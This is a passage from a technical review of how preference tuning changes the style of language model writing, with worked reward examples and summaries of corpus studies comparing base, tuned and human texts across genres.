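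Suppose the reward is linear, w × s, where s is the involvement score and w/β = −0.1, so less involved text always earns more. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(−0.1s) changes its mean by −0.1 times the variance, which is −10 here, and leaves the variance unchanged. Conversation falls from 35 to 25 and academic prose from −15 to −25. The gap between them is still 50, so this is a pure shift.

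**One target for both genres.** Now suppose the reward is highest at a score of −10 and falls off on both sides as −(k/2) × (s + 10)², with k/β = 0.01. This could represent raters who like the same moderately informational style in every genre. The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the target. The old mean's weight is the inverse of the variance, 1/100, and the target's weight is k/β, also 0.01. Because the weights are equal, each new mean is halfway between the old mean and the target, at 12.5 for conversation and −12.5 for academic prose. The gap between the genres shrinks to 25. The new variance is 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50, so the texts within each genre also become more alike.

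**A target for each genre.** If the same curve is centered on 35 for conversation and −15 for academic prose, the means and the gap between them do not change, but the variance still falls to 50.

| Reward | Conversation mean | Academic mean | Gap | Variance in each genre | Form of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 35 | −15 | 50 | 100 | |
| Linear | 25 | −25 | 50 | 100 | Shift |
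| One target of −10 | 12.5 | −12.5 | 25 | 50 | Convergence and narrowing |
| Each genre's own mean | 35 | −15 | 50 | 50 | Narrowing |

A reward that takes genre into account can therefore eliminate convergence between genres but still leave narrowing within them. A developer who gave each genre its own target and then checked only the genre averages would conclude that the problem was gone, even though the conversations had become noticeably more uniform.

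A study could also test the single-target case, which predicts that the gap between genres and the variance within each genre shrink by the same factor, 1/(1 + 100 × k/β), wherever the target is. With ten times the pressure, at k/β = 0.1, the gap would be 4.5 and the variance 9. So if a tuned model's genres had moved closer together while its texts within each genre varied as much as before, a single preferred style would be a poor explanation.

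One simplification that affects the results is the assumption of equal variances. If academic prose had a variance of only 25, the linear reward would move it by −2.5 and conversation by −10, and the gap would shrink to 42.5. The reverse preference, for more involved text, would widen the gap to 57.5. Applying the same preference to every genre can therefore make genres converge or diverge, because the genre with more variance moves further. The same holds for any feature under the covariance formula from Shapira and colleagues.

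The example also treats all the texts in a genre as answers to one prompt. In practice, some of the variation comes from differences between requests, such as those for a letter to a bank and a letter to a grandmother. If these differences accounted for half of the variance of 100, and the reward's target followed each request, that half would remain and the total would fall to about 83 instead of 50. A genre label is better than no label, but a reward that also used the audience and purpose in the prompt could preserve more of the variation within a genre.

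A linear reward is plausible only over a short range, since nobody wants text to become less and less involved without limit. Under stronger optimization pressure, a realistic style reward has to level off or decline at some point, and it then behaves more like a target level of involvement.

### How a majority becomes nearly everyone

A style preference can dominate a model's output even if it is weak or not widely shared. Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when a minority preference almost disappears from the output. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a letter with contractions to the same letter without them, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly gives the version with contractions 0.41 more reward, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

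If raters prefer a letter with contractions to one without by 60 to 40, a model trained at β = 1 writes the two versions in those proportions. At β = 0.1, the reward difference counts ten times as much, so the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model writes the letter with contractions 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues give the general rule that training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 preference becomes 99.9999%.

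This result assumes a perfect reward model, so better preference data wouldn't prevent it. But some of the disagreement among raters is error, and some sharpening helps correct for it, much as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this for their own dataset, in which raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons. The theory gives no way to tell careless raters from raters who like different letters.

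Slocum and colleagues also apply the rule to synonyms: when people have no strong preference between two words, training should still settle on one nearly all of the time. This is slightly overstated, because if raters are exactly indifferent, the rewards are equal and the reference model's proportions survive at any β. With a slight preference of 52 to 48, the favored word reaches 69% at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01. Whether a model loses variety in choices that hardly matter to anyone therefore depends on how low β is and whether the reward model has accidentally picked up a small bias.

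A lopsided reference model leads to a different kind of collapse. If it writes the letter with contractions only 1% of the time, the 60% preference raises that to 1.5% at β = 1. Contractions stay rare because the reference model rarely uses them, even though most raters prefer them. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that one answer was often far more probable than the other. They suspect this is due to differences in length, because the probability of a longer text is a product of more terms. The finding is hard to apply to style, because the probability of a style is the sum of the probabilities of many texts.

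Their remedy, preference matching, changes the penalty so that the optimum reproduces the raters' proportions. Under the same two assumptions, they prove that the penalty must take essentially one form, in which training maximizes the average reward plus the entropy of the model's output. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over answers. This objective does not include the reference model.

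In practice, preference matching produced gibberish. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, versus about 7 with the KL penalty. Perplexity measures how improbable the words in a text are, and low values usually mean fluent text. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model had never learned to score them. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited preference matching to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

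On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this conditional version reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But average answer length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, and the entropy of the output, one measure of its variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Preference matching therefore does not guarantee that output stays as varied.

Preference matching could also make convergence worse. In the worked example with one target, only the reference model separates conversation from academic prose. Pure preference matching discards the reference model, so both genres would end up with a mean of −10. The bias that Xiao and colleagues attribute to the reference model includes information about how people write in each genre. Their conditional version would keep some of that information, because it still excludes texts that are improbable under the reference model.

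Slocum and colleagues propose a different change, which keeps the reference model. They split the KL penalty into two parts, one that favors texts the reference model finds probable and one that favors entropy, and give the second part more weight. The effect is similar to raising the sampling temperature, but for whole texts instead of single tokens. In the worked example, doubling the entropy weight would bring the variance back from 50 to 100 for both kinds of target. The means would not move, so with one target the gap would still be 25. Genre-specific targets move the means but don't restore the variance, so a developer facing both problems might need both changes.

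### Does training have to concentrate on a few outputs?

Recent papers appear to contradict one another about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximizing average reward, under idealized learning dynamics. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the KL penalty prevents collapse.

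Much of the disagreement about how well a KL penalty preserves diversity comes from different comparisons. Without any penalty, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, and a KL penalty clearly adds diversity compared with that. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that output diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. Slocum and colleagues compare the trained model with the raters' own proportions, and by that standard the usual penalty preserves far too little diversity.

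The proof that collapse can't happen uses a weak definition of collapse. It shows only that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. The 20% minority that ends up with 0.0001% of the output meets this condition, but a corpus study would almost certainly miss it.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that whether the optimal model gives varied answers depends on the rewards, the reference model and β. They treat training as matching the optimal distribution and analyze the shape of that distribution. Differences in reward have exponential effects, so at β = 0.001 a reward advantage of 0.01 makes an answer about 22,000 times as probable as another that is equally likely under the reference model. With settings like these, a model that writes nearly the same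 thing every time is optimal under the objective, so a better training algorithm would not make its output more varied.

When two answers earn the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. In RLVR, every correct answer typically earns the same reward. If a model explains a proof formally 90% of the time and informally 10% of the time, and both explanations are equally likely to be correct, RLVR should leave the proportions at 90 to 10 however low β is. Style should drift under RLVR only if it correlates with correctness or if training systematically falls short of the optimum.

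KL-regularized training doesn't always concentrate the output distribution. The linear reward in the worked example left the variance unchanged, and a reward with two separate peaks could increase it. The distribution concentrates when the rewards of otherwise plausible answers differ by much more than β, and finding out how often that happens for features such as noun rates requires measuring real reward models.

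### When raters judge for different purposes

Raters may also disagree because they imagine different situations. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. This often includes the audience and the rater's idea of what the comparison is for, but not a genre that the prompt names.

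Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model combines such judgements by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can take any form.

Suppose raters compare a chatty, a neutral and a formal version of a cover letter, and the prompt doesn't name the employer. Sixty percent imagine a startup and prefer the chatty version, then the neutral, then the formal. The other 40% imagine a law firm and rank them in reverse. The chatty letter beats each of the others 60% of the time, the neutral letter wins half of its comparisons, and the formal letter wins 40%. The reward model therefore ranks the chatty letter first.

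This ranking ignores how much better one letter is than another, because each comparison records only which letter won. A chatty letter might ruin an application to a law firm, while a neutral one would do reasonably well anywhere. Averaging each letter's quality across the groups would then favor the neutral version. Optimization makes the result more extreme. If the reference model writes all three versions equally often, fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to these comparisons and training at β = 0.1 gives a model that writes the chatty version about 93% of the time.

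Pooling is harmless if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average value. This might hold for raters who are tired or inattentive. That condition fails for the cover letters, because the chatty version divides raters more than the neutral one does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, so better analysis of existing preference data may not be enough.

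Pooling alone, as in the cover-letter example, narrows a genre because one version crowds out the others. It makes genres converge only if the same purpose wins in many of them. That could happen if most raters judge every text as a reply from a helpful assistant, whether the prompt asked for a eulogy or a press release. The InstructGPT evaluation form would have encouraged that reading, because it asked what suits a customer assistant. If raters instead mostly judge stories as stories and abstracts as abstracts, pooling would make each genre more uniform but keep the two distinct.

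Distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, at least detects the problem. The reward model outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of one number, and an answer that divides raters gets a wide range. From these ranges they calculate an r², the share of the variation in reward that the visible text explains. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, although the model was given no information that there were two sets of instructions.

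Researchers could run the same calculation separately for letters, stories and abstracts. A low r² for letters would indicate that something unrecorded affects how raters judge them. Researchers would still have to ask the raters whether the reader they had in mind was that unrecorded factor.

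## Comparisons of finished models with human texts

Tuned models write measurably differently from people in every genre the main studies cover. A smaller group of studies also compares a model's genres with one another, and most find that these differ less than genres do in human writing. Nearly all of this work tests only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training caused the differences.

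### Seven open models in five registers

The most detailed comparison is a May 2026 study by Nieth and colleagues. They tested seven tuned models with public weights, all released in 2024 or 2025: Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and two sizes each of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 (B means billions of parameters). The human texts were recorded conversations, introductions to computational linguistics papers, wikiHow instructions, stories from a Reddit forum and BBC news reports. All predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to exclude text written by models.

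Every model was outside the human-to-human range in every register. The models' ranking varied by register, and larger models did not reliably do better. The Qwen models came closest to the human texts in three registers, although they are much smaller than Apertus 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Register | Closest to human text | Feature that the models overuse there | Variance compared with human text | Accuracy of a human-or-model classifier |
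|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Qwen 3 | Phrases such as "the flat *in which* we lived" | Higher | 99% |
| Research introductions | Apertus 70B | Split infinitives, phrases joined by *and* | Mostly lower | 95% |
| How-to articles | Apertus 70B | None singled out | Lower | 92% |
| Stories | Qwen 3 | Past participle clauses ("*Built in 1900*, the house...") | Lower | 92% |
| News | Qwen 3 | *That*-clauses as subjects | Lower | 95% |

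The distances were largest in conversation, generally many times those for how-to articles, although the human-to-human range was about the same in both. Part of this probably comes from comparing speech with writing. The prompt asked the models to write a conversation, whereas the human texts are transcripts of people talking, with false starts and unfinished sentences that a playwright would mostly leave out too. Nieth and colleagues had no human-written dialogue to compare, so it's unclear how much of the distance is specific to models.

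Adding one to three human examples to the prompt usually brought the models only slightly closer to the human texts. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which improved a lot in stories and news, where it had started far off. In conversation, though, it did better with one example than with two or three. No model reached the human range in any register, so pasting in a few samples would not have fixed the problem for users.

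Some differences from human texts appear in almost every model and register. The models use more present participle clauses ("*Rubbing his eyes*, he opened the door"), more nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as *negotiation*), more adjectives before nouns, and longer words. They use fewer past tense verbs. The exceptions are all in stories, and most involve the Qwen models. Reinhart and colleagues had reported the same overuse of participle clauses and nominalizations in 2025.

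One story prompt is about how a Jeep ended up in a rooftop office. In the human story, a student explains to a police officer that it began with a roommate's leftover pizza. Gemma 3 12B's opening has ten adjectives before nouns, compared with two in the human opening, and likens the narrator's brain to "a finely tuned engine of legal arguments and negotiations". In both the Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B stories, the narrator rubs their temples almost immediately. All three models use present participle clauses, while the human writer uses none.

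Registers may be converging in their use of nouns other than nominalizations. The models use more of these nouns than people do in conversation, stories and how-to articles, but fewer in research introductions, where people use many. Changes in opposite directions like these bring registers closer together. But the models also overuse nominalizations in research introductions, and Biber's feature list counts those separately, so their total number of nouns there may not be lower.

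The dimension scores can also mislead. On Dimension 2, every model except Apertus wrote research introductions that scored as more narrative than the human ones. The higher scores may reflect present participle clauses, which count toward Dimension 2 and which the models overuse nearly everywhere, rather than more story-like writing.

The models' texts tended to vary less than human texts in four of the five registers, though Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within the human range for research introductions. In the fifth register, conversation, the models' texts varied more. Standardization may explain some of this. People rarely say "in which" in casual speech, so its rate barely varies between human conversations, and even occasional use by a model looks extreme. If the standard deviation were 0.2 per 1,000 words for people and 1 for a model, this one feature would add 25 to the model's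 total variance, compared with a human total of 67 for all 67 features.

How models differ from human writers probably depends in part on register. Separate logistic regression classifiers for each register, using the 67 features, were 92% to 99% accurate, but a single one for all five registers reached only 88%. If models differed from people in the same way in every register, the single classifier should have been nearly as accurate as the separate ones. This evidence is weak, because mixing registers also adds variation unrelated to who wrote a text.

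None of these results measures how far apart a model's own registers are, but another researcher could calculate this from the code and results that Nieth and colleagues have published.

### Comparing a model's registers with one another

An early multidimensional study, *AI-generated vs human-authored texts* (Berber Sardinha, 2024), has the same limitation. It placed GPT texts and human speech and writing on the five main dimensions from Biber's 1988 analysis. The GPT texts generally didn't resemble the human ones, and a discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best separates two groups, could identify them fairly easily. But this doesn't show that the GPT registers were less distinct from each other than human registers are, because a model that had only shifted would also be easy to identify.

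Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, directly tested the difference between a model's own registers. In November 2023, they used two sets of prompts to have ChatGPT-3.5 write college essays and Wikipedia articles on the same topics as 50 human essays and 50 human articles. The first set only asked for an argumentative college essay or a Wikipedia article. The second asked for 1,000 words and, for the essays, told the model to pretend to be a college student.

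The researchers counted 27 function words, such as *the*, *not* and *that*, and reduced the counts to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. One can calculate from their test statistics how often a randomly chosen essay scores higher than a randomly chosen article. 50% means no consistent difference, and 100% means that every essay scores higher than every article. On the first dimension, human essays scored higher 98% of the time. ChatGPT's essays did so 93% of the time with the first set of prompts and 52% with the second.

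The same model can therefore seem to have kept most of a register difference or lost all of it, depending on the prompt. Surprisingly, the prompts that described the writer produced the smaller difference, though they also asked for a specific length, which may have affected the result. Dentella and colleagues did not test prompts in advance. Better prompts might have produced more variation, but most users don't test their prompts either.

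The 52% probably reflects very close averages for the two registers, rather than a wider spread of scores. ChatGPT's scores on that dimension were less spread out than the human scores, which on its own would have made the registers easier to separate.

A multidimensional analysis of the human texts and the second set of ChatGPT texts, using 20 features, gave a similar result. Its first dimension contrasts verbs and pronouns with nouns and adjectives, much like Biber's. On this dimension, human essays scored far from human Wikipedia articles, but ChatGPT's essays and articles both scored like human Wikipedia articles. The two registers therefore converged in ChatGPT's texts, almost entirely because of the essays. The second dimension mainly separated ChatGPT texts from human texts, which is a known risk when a new factor analysis includes both.

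ChatGPT appears to miss some differences as large as those between *Time* magazine and newspapers, two closely related sources. *Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (April 2026) compared 100 ChatGPT texts with 100 human ones, all journal articles or textbook excerpts in biology and history. ChatGPT matched human style moderately well in journal articles and less well in textbooks. Its biology textbooks often had the dense, technical style of a journal article, whereas human authors write more simply for students. The evidence is fairly thin because each combination of genre and discipline had an average of only 25 texts from each source.

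A study by Shimazumi and Berber Sardinha covers far more registers, 16 in total. As Berber Sardinha (2025) describes in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*, they collected 500 sample texts from English-language teaching materials and had ChatGPT-3.5 write a counterpart to each. Their main dimension runs from personal opinion and engagement with the reader to technical analysis. In nearly every register, ChatGPT's average was closer to zero than the human average or further toward the technical end. The difference was large in registers where people write personally and smaller in essays, reports and CVs, where the human texts were already impersonal. The results combine convergence with a shift toward impersonal writing.

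One of ChatGPT's informal letters contains the sentence "Commendably, zoos contribute to education, conservation, and research". Berber Sardinha calls this "register metamorphosis", meaning that a text looks like one register but has the grammar of another. The prompting method may have contributed. ChatGPT read each human text, wrote a task description, and then wrote a new text from that description. If the description was dry or left out the personal tone, the new text would probably be less personal too. The number of texts is also uneven, from 93 essays to three brochures.

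*Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (2025) covers more models but gives less detail about registers. It uses texts from RAID, a 2024 dataset, generated by 11 models in eight domains with four sampling methods. Style varied across domains in both human and model texts, but more in the human texts. Newer models also varied by similar amounts. The paper concludes that machine-generated text is becoming more homogeneous, but less variation overall could mean convergence between domains, narrowing within them, or both.

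The direction of a change also does not show whether texts became less varied or only shifted together. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), GPT-5.4 rewrote personal recollections, oral-history transcripts and Reddit posts. Twelve of 13 measures moved in the same direction in all three sources. Words became longer, for example, and function words rarer. The paper describes this as a compression of variation within each source, but a shift that left the variation intact would produce the same matching directions. Contractions are clearer evidence of convergence, because GPT-5.4 removed them from the transcripts, which had many, and added a few to the recollections, which had few.

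### Two generations of models writing news

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models on one genre, the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles. The older models were base models from 2023 (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral), and the newer ones were tuned models (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later version of Mistral, and GPT-4o). Each model received a headline and the first three words of the paragraph.

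The researchers analyzed every sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand for computers. It identifies the constructions in a sentence and assigns each word a type according to its grammatical behavior, such as a verb that takes an object. They then measured diversity with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for species. If p is the share of each type, the index is

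−Σ p ln p

The index rises with the number of construction types and with how evenly a writer uses them. Two types that each make up half of a corpus give an index of 0.69, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33.

People used the most diverse constructions, and the newer models used the least diverse. The 2023 base models used more diverse word types than people did, and the newer models again were the least diverse. Lead paragraphs written by people hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

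| | Human leads | 2023 base models | Newer tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length in tokens | 22 | 18–19 | 26–30 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 32–33% | 35–39% | 1–4% |
| Fragments | 12–13% | 10–13% | 2% |
| Sentences the grammar could analyze | 93–95% | 96–98% | 98–99% |

The newer models wrote longer sentences, but the grammar parsed them faster than human sentences. These models also used fewer names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. Gude and colleagues suspect that this results from training against false statements. Leaving out such details would be sensible in this task, because a model given only a headline would have to invent its quotations.

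This study cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because the base and tuned models also differ in size, pretraining data and prompts. The base models continued the text, whereas the tuned models received instructions to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences. Those instructions alone could have removed some of the fragments. Mistral 7B comes closest to a matched pair, and its average sentence grew from 18 to 26 tokens, but its version and prompt also changed.

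The Shannon index also measures narrowing only indirectly, because it pools all the sentences in a corpus and could be high even if every paragraph used the same rich mix of constructions. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), an earlier study with the same grammar, measures narrowing more directly by comparing individual journalists. Two journalists differed more from each other than a journalist did from a model, so the model looked like an "average" author. The study used the 2023 base models, which suggests that some of this averaging happens before preference training.

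### Models from 2026

Most of the models in these studies were well behind the best available by late 2026, but texts by more recent models are still easy to distinguish from human writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (August 2026) includes 2,500 texts each by Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, spread evenly over five domains. A classifier could separate both models' texts from human writing using the same set of features. Vocabulary diversity was the most informative feature for Gemini and the fourth most for GPT, but most of the other useful features differed between the two models.

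*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, October 2026) compared nine more capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, with human texts of roughly matching genres. The models chatted, fixed bugs in code, and wrote school essays. All nine used rare word combinations more often than the human texts did, and more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a person or an animal, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". In chat, most of them stacked more nouns and left out more optional words such as *that*.

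The most recent comparison, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), appeared on December 1. It collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs, with 25 prompts per genre. The newest model came out in October 2026. Other models were asked to name the lab behind each text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right at least about 98% of the time for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

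The clues behind this easy recognition varied with genre rather than forming a single house style for each lab. According to the models' explanations, GPT's stories have clipped dialogue, while its news articles hedge their claims and point out gaps in the evidence. Claude's news articles include reactions from several parties, and its opinion pieces concede a point before countering it. A few habits carried over between genres, such as GPT's frequent use of aphorisms in both stories and opinion pieces.

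These profiles come from explanations rather than counts, and they include only clues that set one lab apart from the others, so they would miss any habit that all the labs shared. Neither Desai and colleagues nor the other two studies report how much a model's writing differs between genres. The three studies show that recent models differ from people and adapt to genre in some respects, but they do not show whether the models adapt as much as people do.

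### Why these studies cannot identify a cause

Comparing different tuned models is a poor way to find out what preference optimization does. In every register except conversation, Apertus 70B, which was trained on about 4 million instruction examples, was closer to human text than Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained on over 10 million. Nieth and colleagues suggest from this that tuning matters, but the two models also used different preference methods and pretraining objectives, and their pretraining data may have differed as well. Any of these training choices could explain why models from the same family wrote alike even when they differed greatly in size.

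Berber Sardinha traces the cause to pretraining. Web text has no register labels and contains few personal letters or classroom conversations, so a model may default to the kinds of writing it has seen most. He calls this a "register deficit". This cannot be the whole explanation if base models, which learned from the same unlabeled data, vary their language well when they continue a text.

Later training that involves no human preferences could also change grammar. Clark and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that they trained to turn structured data into sentences, rewarding correct sentences and penalizing long ones. Without a KL penalty, the model came to omit the optional *that* over 98% of the time in the constructions it had practiced, whereas people keep or omit it depending on the context. It also omitted *that* more often in constructions it had not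 practiced. A similar pressure for brevity on every kind of text could reduce differences between registers, since omitting *that* is typical of conversation and rare in academic prose.

The ChatGPT essays and articles allow a rough check of the idea that raters want one style everywhere. A reward with a single target style would shrink the gap between genres and the variance within them by the same factor. On the first function-word dimension, the interquartile ranges that Dentella and colleagues report imply a variance of roughly 60–70% of the human level, so a similar share of the gap should have survived, but almost none did with the second set of prompts. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the idea, because the prediction compares a model before and after training, and human texts are an imperfect substitute for the model before training.

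Milička and colleagues avoid this problem by testing base models alongside tuned ones, which none of the other multidimensional comparisons here does.

### Is human text the right yardstick?

One objection to all these comparisons is that an assistant should not be expected to write like a person. A chatbot answers a stranger's question at once, often about a subject the stranger knows little about, and has no personal experience to report. Biber and Conrad define registers by their situation of use, so chatbot answers may form their own register. If so, their differences from human texts need not be flaws, just as the differences between news reports and conversation are not.

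The objection is convincing for direct answers to questions, but weaker when someone asks for a text to use elsewhere. A friend who receives an informal letter will read it as a letter, whoever wrote it, and a student will use a biology textbook as a textbook. Such texts are used in the same situations as their human counterparts, so human writing is good evidence of what suits those situations.

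Matching human texts exactly would be a strange goal. Few users want the false starts of real speech in a written dialogue, or invented quotations in a news report. The human essays in the ChatGPT study came from college students, and a user who asks for an essay may want something more polished. Nieth and colleagues caution that the most human-like texts are not necessarily the most fluent, accurate or convincing.

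The study of English-teaching materials partly answers this concern. Its human texts were examples that textbook authors and exam publishers had chosen as models for students, rather than spontaneous letters or reviews. They are artificial in much the same way as ChatGPT's texts and serve the same purpose. ChatGPT's versions were nevertheless more impersonal, so the gap isn't just a difference between polished and natural writing.

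Convergence between genres matters whether or not human text is the ideal, because readers lose a useful distinction when a model's textbooks read like its journal articles. Human texts serve here mainly to show how much two genres can differ. Researchers could use the model's own base version as a similar reference point, without assuming that an assistant should sound human.

Another reply is that some of the differences make texts harder to read. Clark and colleagues chose their features because earlier experiments had linked them to reading difficulty. For instance, readers have to work out which noun modifies which in a long string of nouns, and they have to hold more in memory when related words are far apart. Readers face these difficulties whether the text is a letter or a new kind of chatbot answer.

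To check whether the models had simpler ways to say the same thing, Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the difficult features became less common in chat and coding, but the changes were smaller in essays. Translation software favors common wording, so it might simplify almost any text. However, the Llama models' rare word combinations changed little or not at all, which suggests that translation alone doesn't explain the effect.

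Clark and colleagues did not measure how well people understood the texts, so the added difficulty for readers is an inference from earlier research. If the difficulty is real, it is partly avoidable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on these features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the confidence intervals did not overlap.

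## Comparisons of base and tuned versions of the same model

In English, tuned models usually differ more from the human text they are continuing than their base versions do. It is much less clear whether tuning also makes genres more alike, because most studies comparing base and tuned versions either average over genres or test only one.

### Why matched pairs are stronger evidence

A base model and the assistant trained from it share their architecture, size and pretraining data. If the two write differently given the same prompt, the later training must be the reason. Comparing them also tests Berber Sardinha's "register deficit", because a gap in the pretraining data would affect both.

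The base version is an imperfect control. Web text collected since ChatGPT's release includes chatbot answers, so a recent base model may already have picked up some of the assistant style. If so, comparing it with the tuned version understates the effect of tuning. Milička and colleagues therefore put particular weight on davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model that was probably trained on little or no such text. They compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the air.

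### Llama 3 before and after tuning

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) is the best-known comparison. It uses two parallel corpora, each built from 12,000 human texts. The first covers academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and TV scripts. The second draws on eight registers of the Corpus of Contemporary American English to check whether the results generalize.

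The researchers took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first chunk to GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B, asked each model for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second chunk. If any model refused or gave an unusable answer, they dropped that text for all the models. This left 8,290 texts in the first corpus, which lost nearly a third, and 9,615 in the second. If models refused violent or sexual passages more often, the remaining texts contain less violence and sex than the original set.

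Reinhart and colleagues then counted 66 of Biber's features. The table lists the largest differences they highlight for GPT-4o in the first corpus. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations, so it also reflects how much the feature normally varies.

| Feature | GPT-4o's rate relative to human text | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Present participle clauses | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
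| *That*-clauses as subjects | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalizations | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrases joined by *and* | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

GPT-4o used two participle clauses in one sentence about a wrestling match: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o used passives without a named agent about half as often as people did.

The tuned Llama models overused the same four features as GPT-4o, while their base versions stayed much closer to human rates, which indicates that the overuse comes from tuning. The GPT-4o figures alone don't show this, because OpenAI has not released a base version of that model. Among the Llama models, size made little difference.

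All four Llama versions joined clauses with *and* or *but* more often than people do, and used fewer softening words such as *barely* and *nearly*. These differences probably come from pretraining, because the base versions already had them. Both GPT-4o models differed from people in the opposite direction.

Vocabulary followed the same pattern as grammar. GPT-4o used *camaraderie* at 162 times the human rate, and *tapestry* appeared in 23% of its texts, although fiction is only one of six genres in the corpus. The tuned Llama models overused similar words, such as *palpable* and *unease*. The base models' most overused words seem accidental. For example, Llama 3 8B overused *Deborah* largely because it repeated the name 308 times in a single text.

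Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers on the 66 features. One identified the source of a text, out of people and the six models, with 66% accuracy, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of model texts as human.

Random forests, which can use combinations of features, typically distinguished human text from a single model's text with 93–98% accuracy, even when they were trained on one corpus and tested on the other. A simpler method that only adds up weighted feature rates did about as well for the tuned models but reached only about 75% for the Llama base models. The base models therefore differ from people mainly in how they combine features, while the tuned models also differ clearly in how often they use individual features.

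### Why pooled rates cannot show convergence

Reinhart and colleagues conclude that language models do not vary their language with context as people do. They may well be right, but their main rates pool all the genres, and very different changes can produce the same pooled rate. Suppose people use 10 nominalizations per 1,000 words in speech and 40 in academic prose, for an average of 25. A tuned model would average 50 if it doubled both rates, which would widen the gap between the genres from 30 to 60, or if it used 50 in both genres, which would eliminate the gap.

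The vocabulary results are better evidence of lost variation, because words that suit fiction also appeared in other genres. The grammatical signs of tuning may depend on genre. When the researchers applied their classifiers to abstracts written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply. Classifiers trained on tuned models still did better than chance, but those trained on the Llama base models did not. However, this test changed the model as well as the genre, so either could explain the drop.

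Calculating the spread of genre means for each Llama version would answer the question directly. The first corpus could be used for this because it has six genres.

### Movement along Biber's dimensions

Milička and colleagues kept texts separate by genre and placed them on Biber's dimensions. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) describes the two collections of model texts used in this work. AI-Brown has continuations of 500 English texts, and AI-Koditex has continuations of 676 Czech ones. Each English continuation could be compared with the remaining 1,500 or so words by the human author.

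Their benchmark calculates a score for each dimension:

average difference between human and model text / standard error of the difference between the two parts of a human text

The denominator accounts for the normal drift within a human text, but it is a standard error, so it also shrinks as the number of texts grows. Suppose a model's continuations are 6 points too low on Dimension 1, and the differences between the two parts of human texts have a standard deviation of 10. With 500 texts, the standard error is 0.45 and the model scores 13. With 2,000 texts, the standard error is 0.22 and the same model scores 27. The benchmark can rank models on the same corpus, but its values don't measure how large a shift would seem to a reader.

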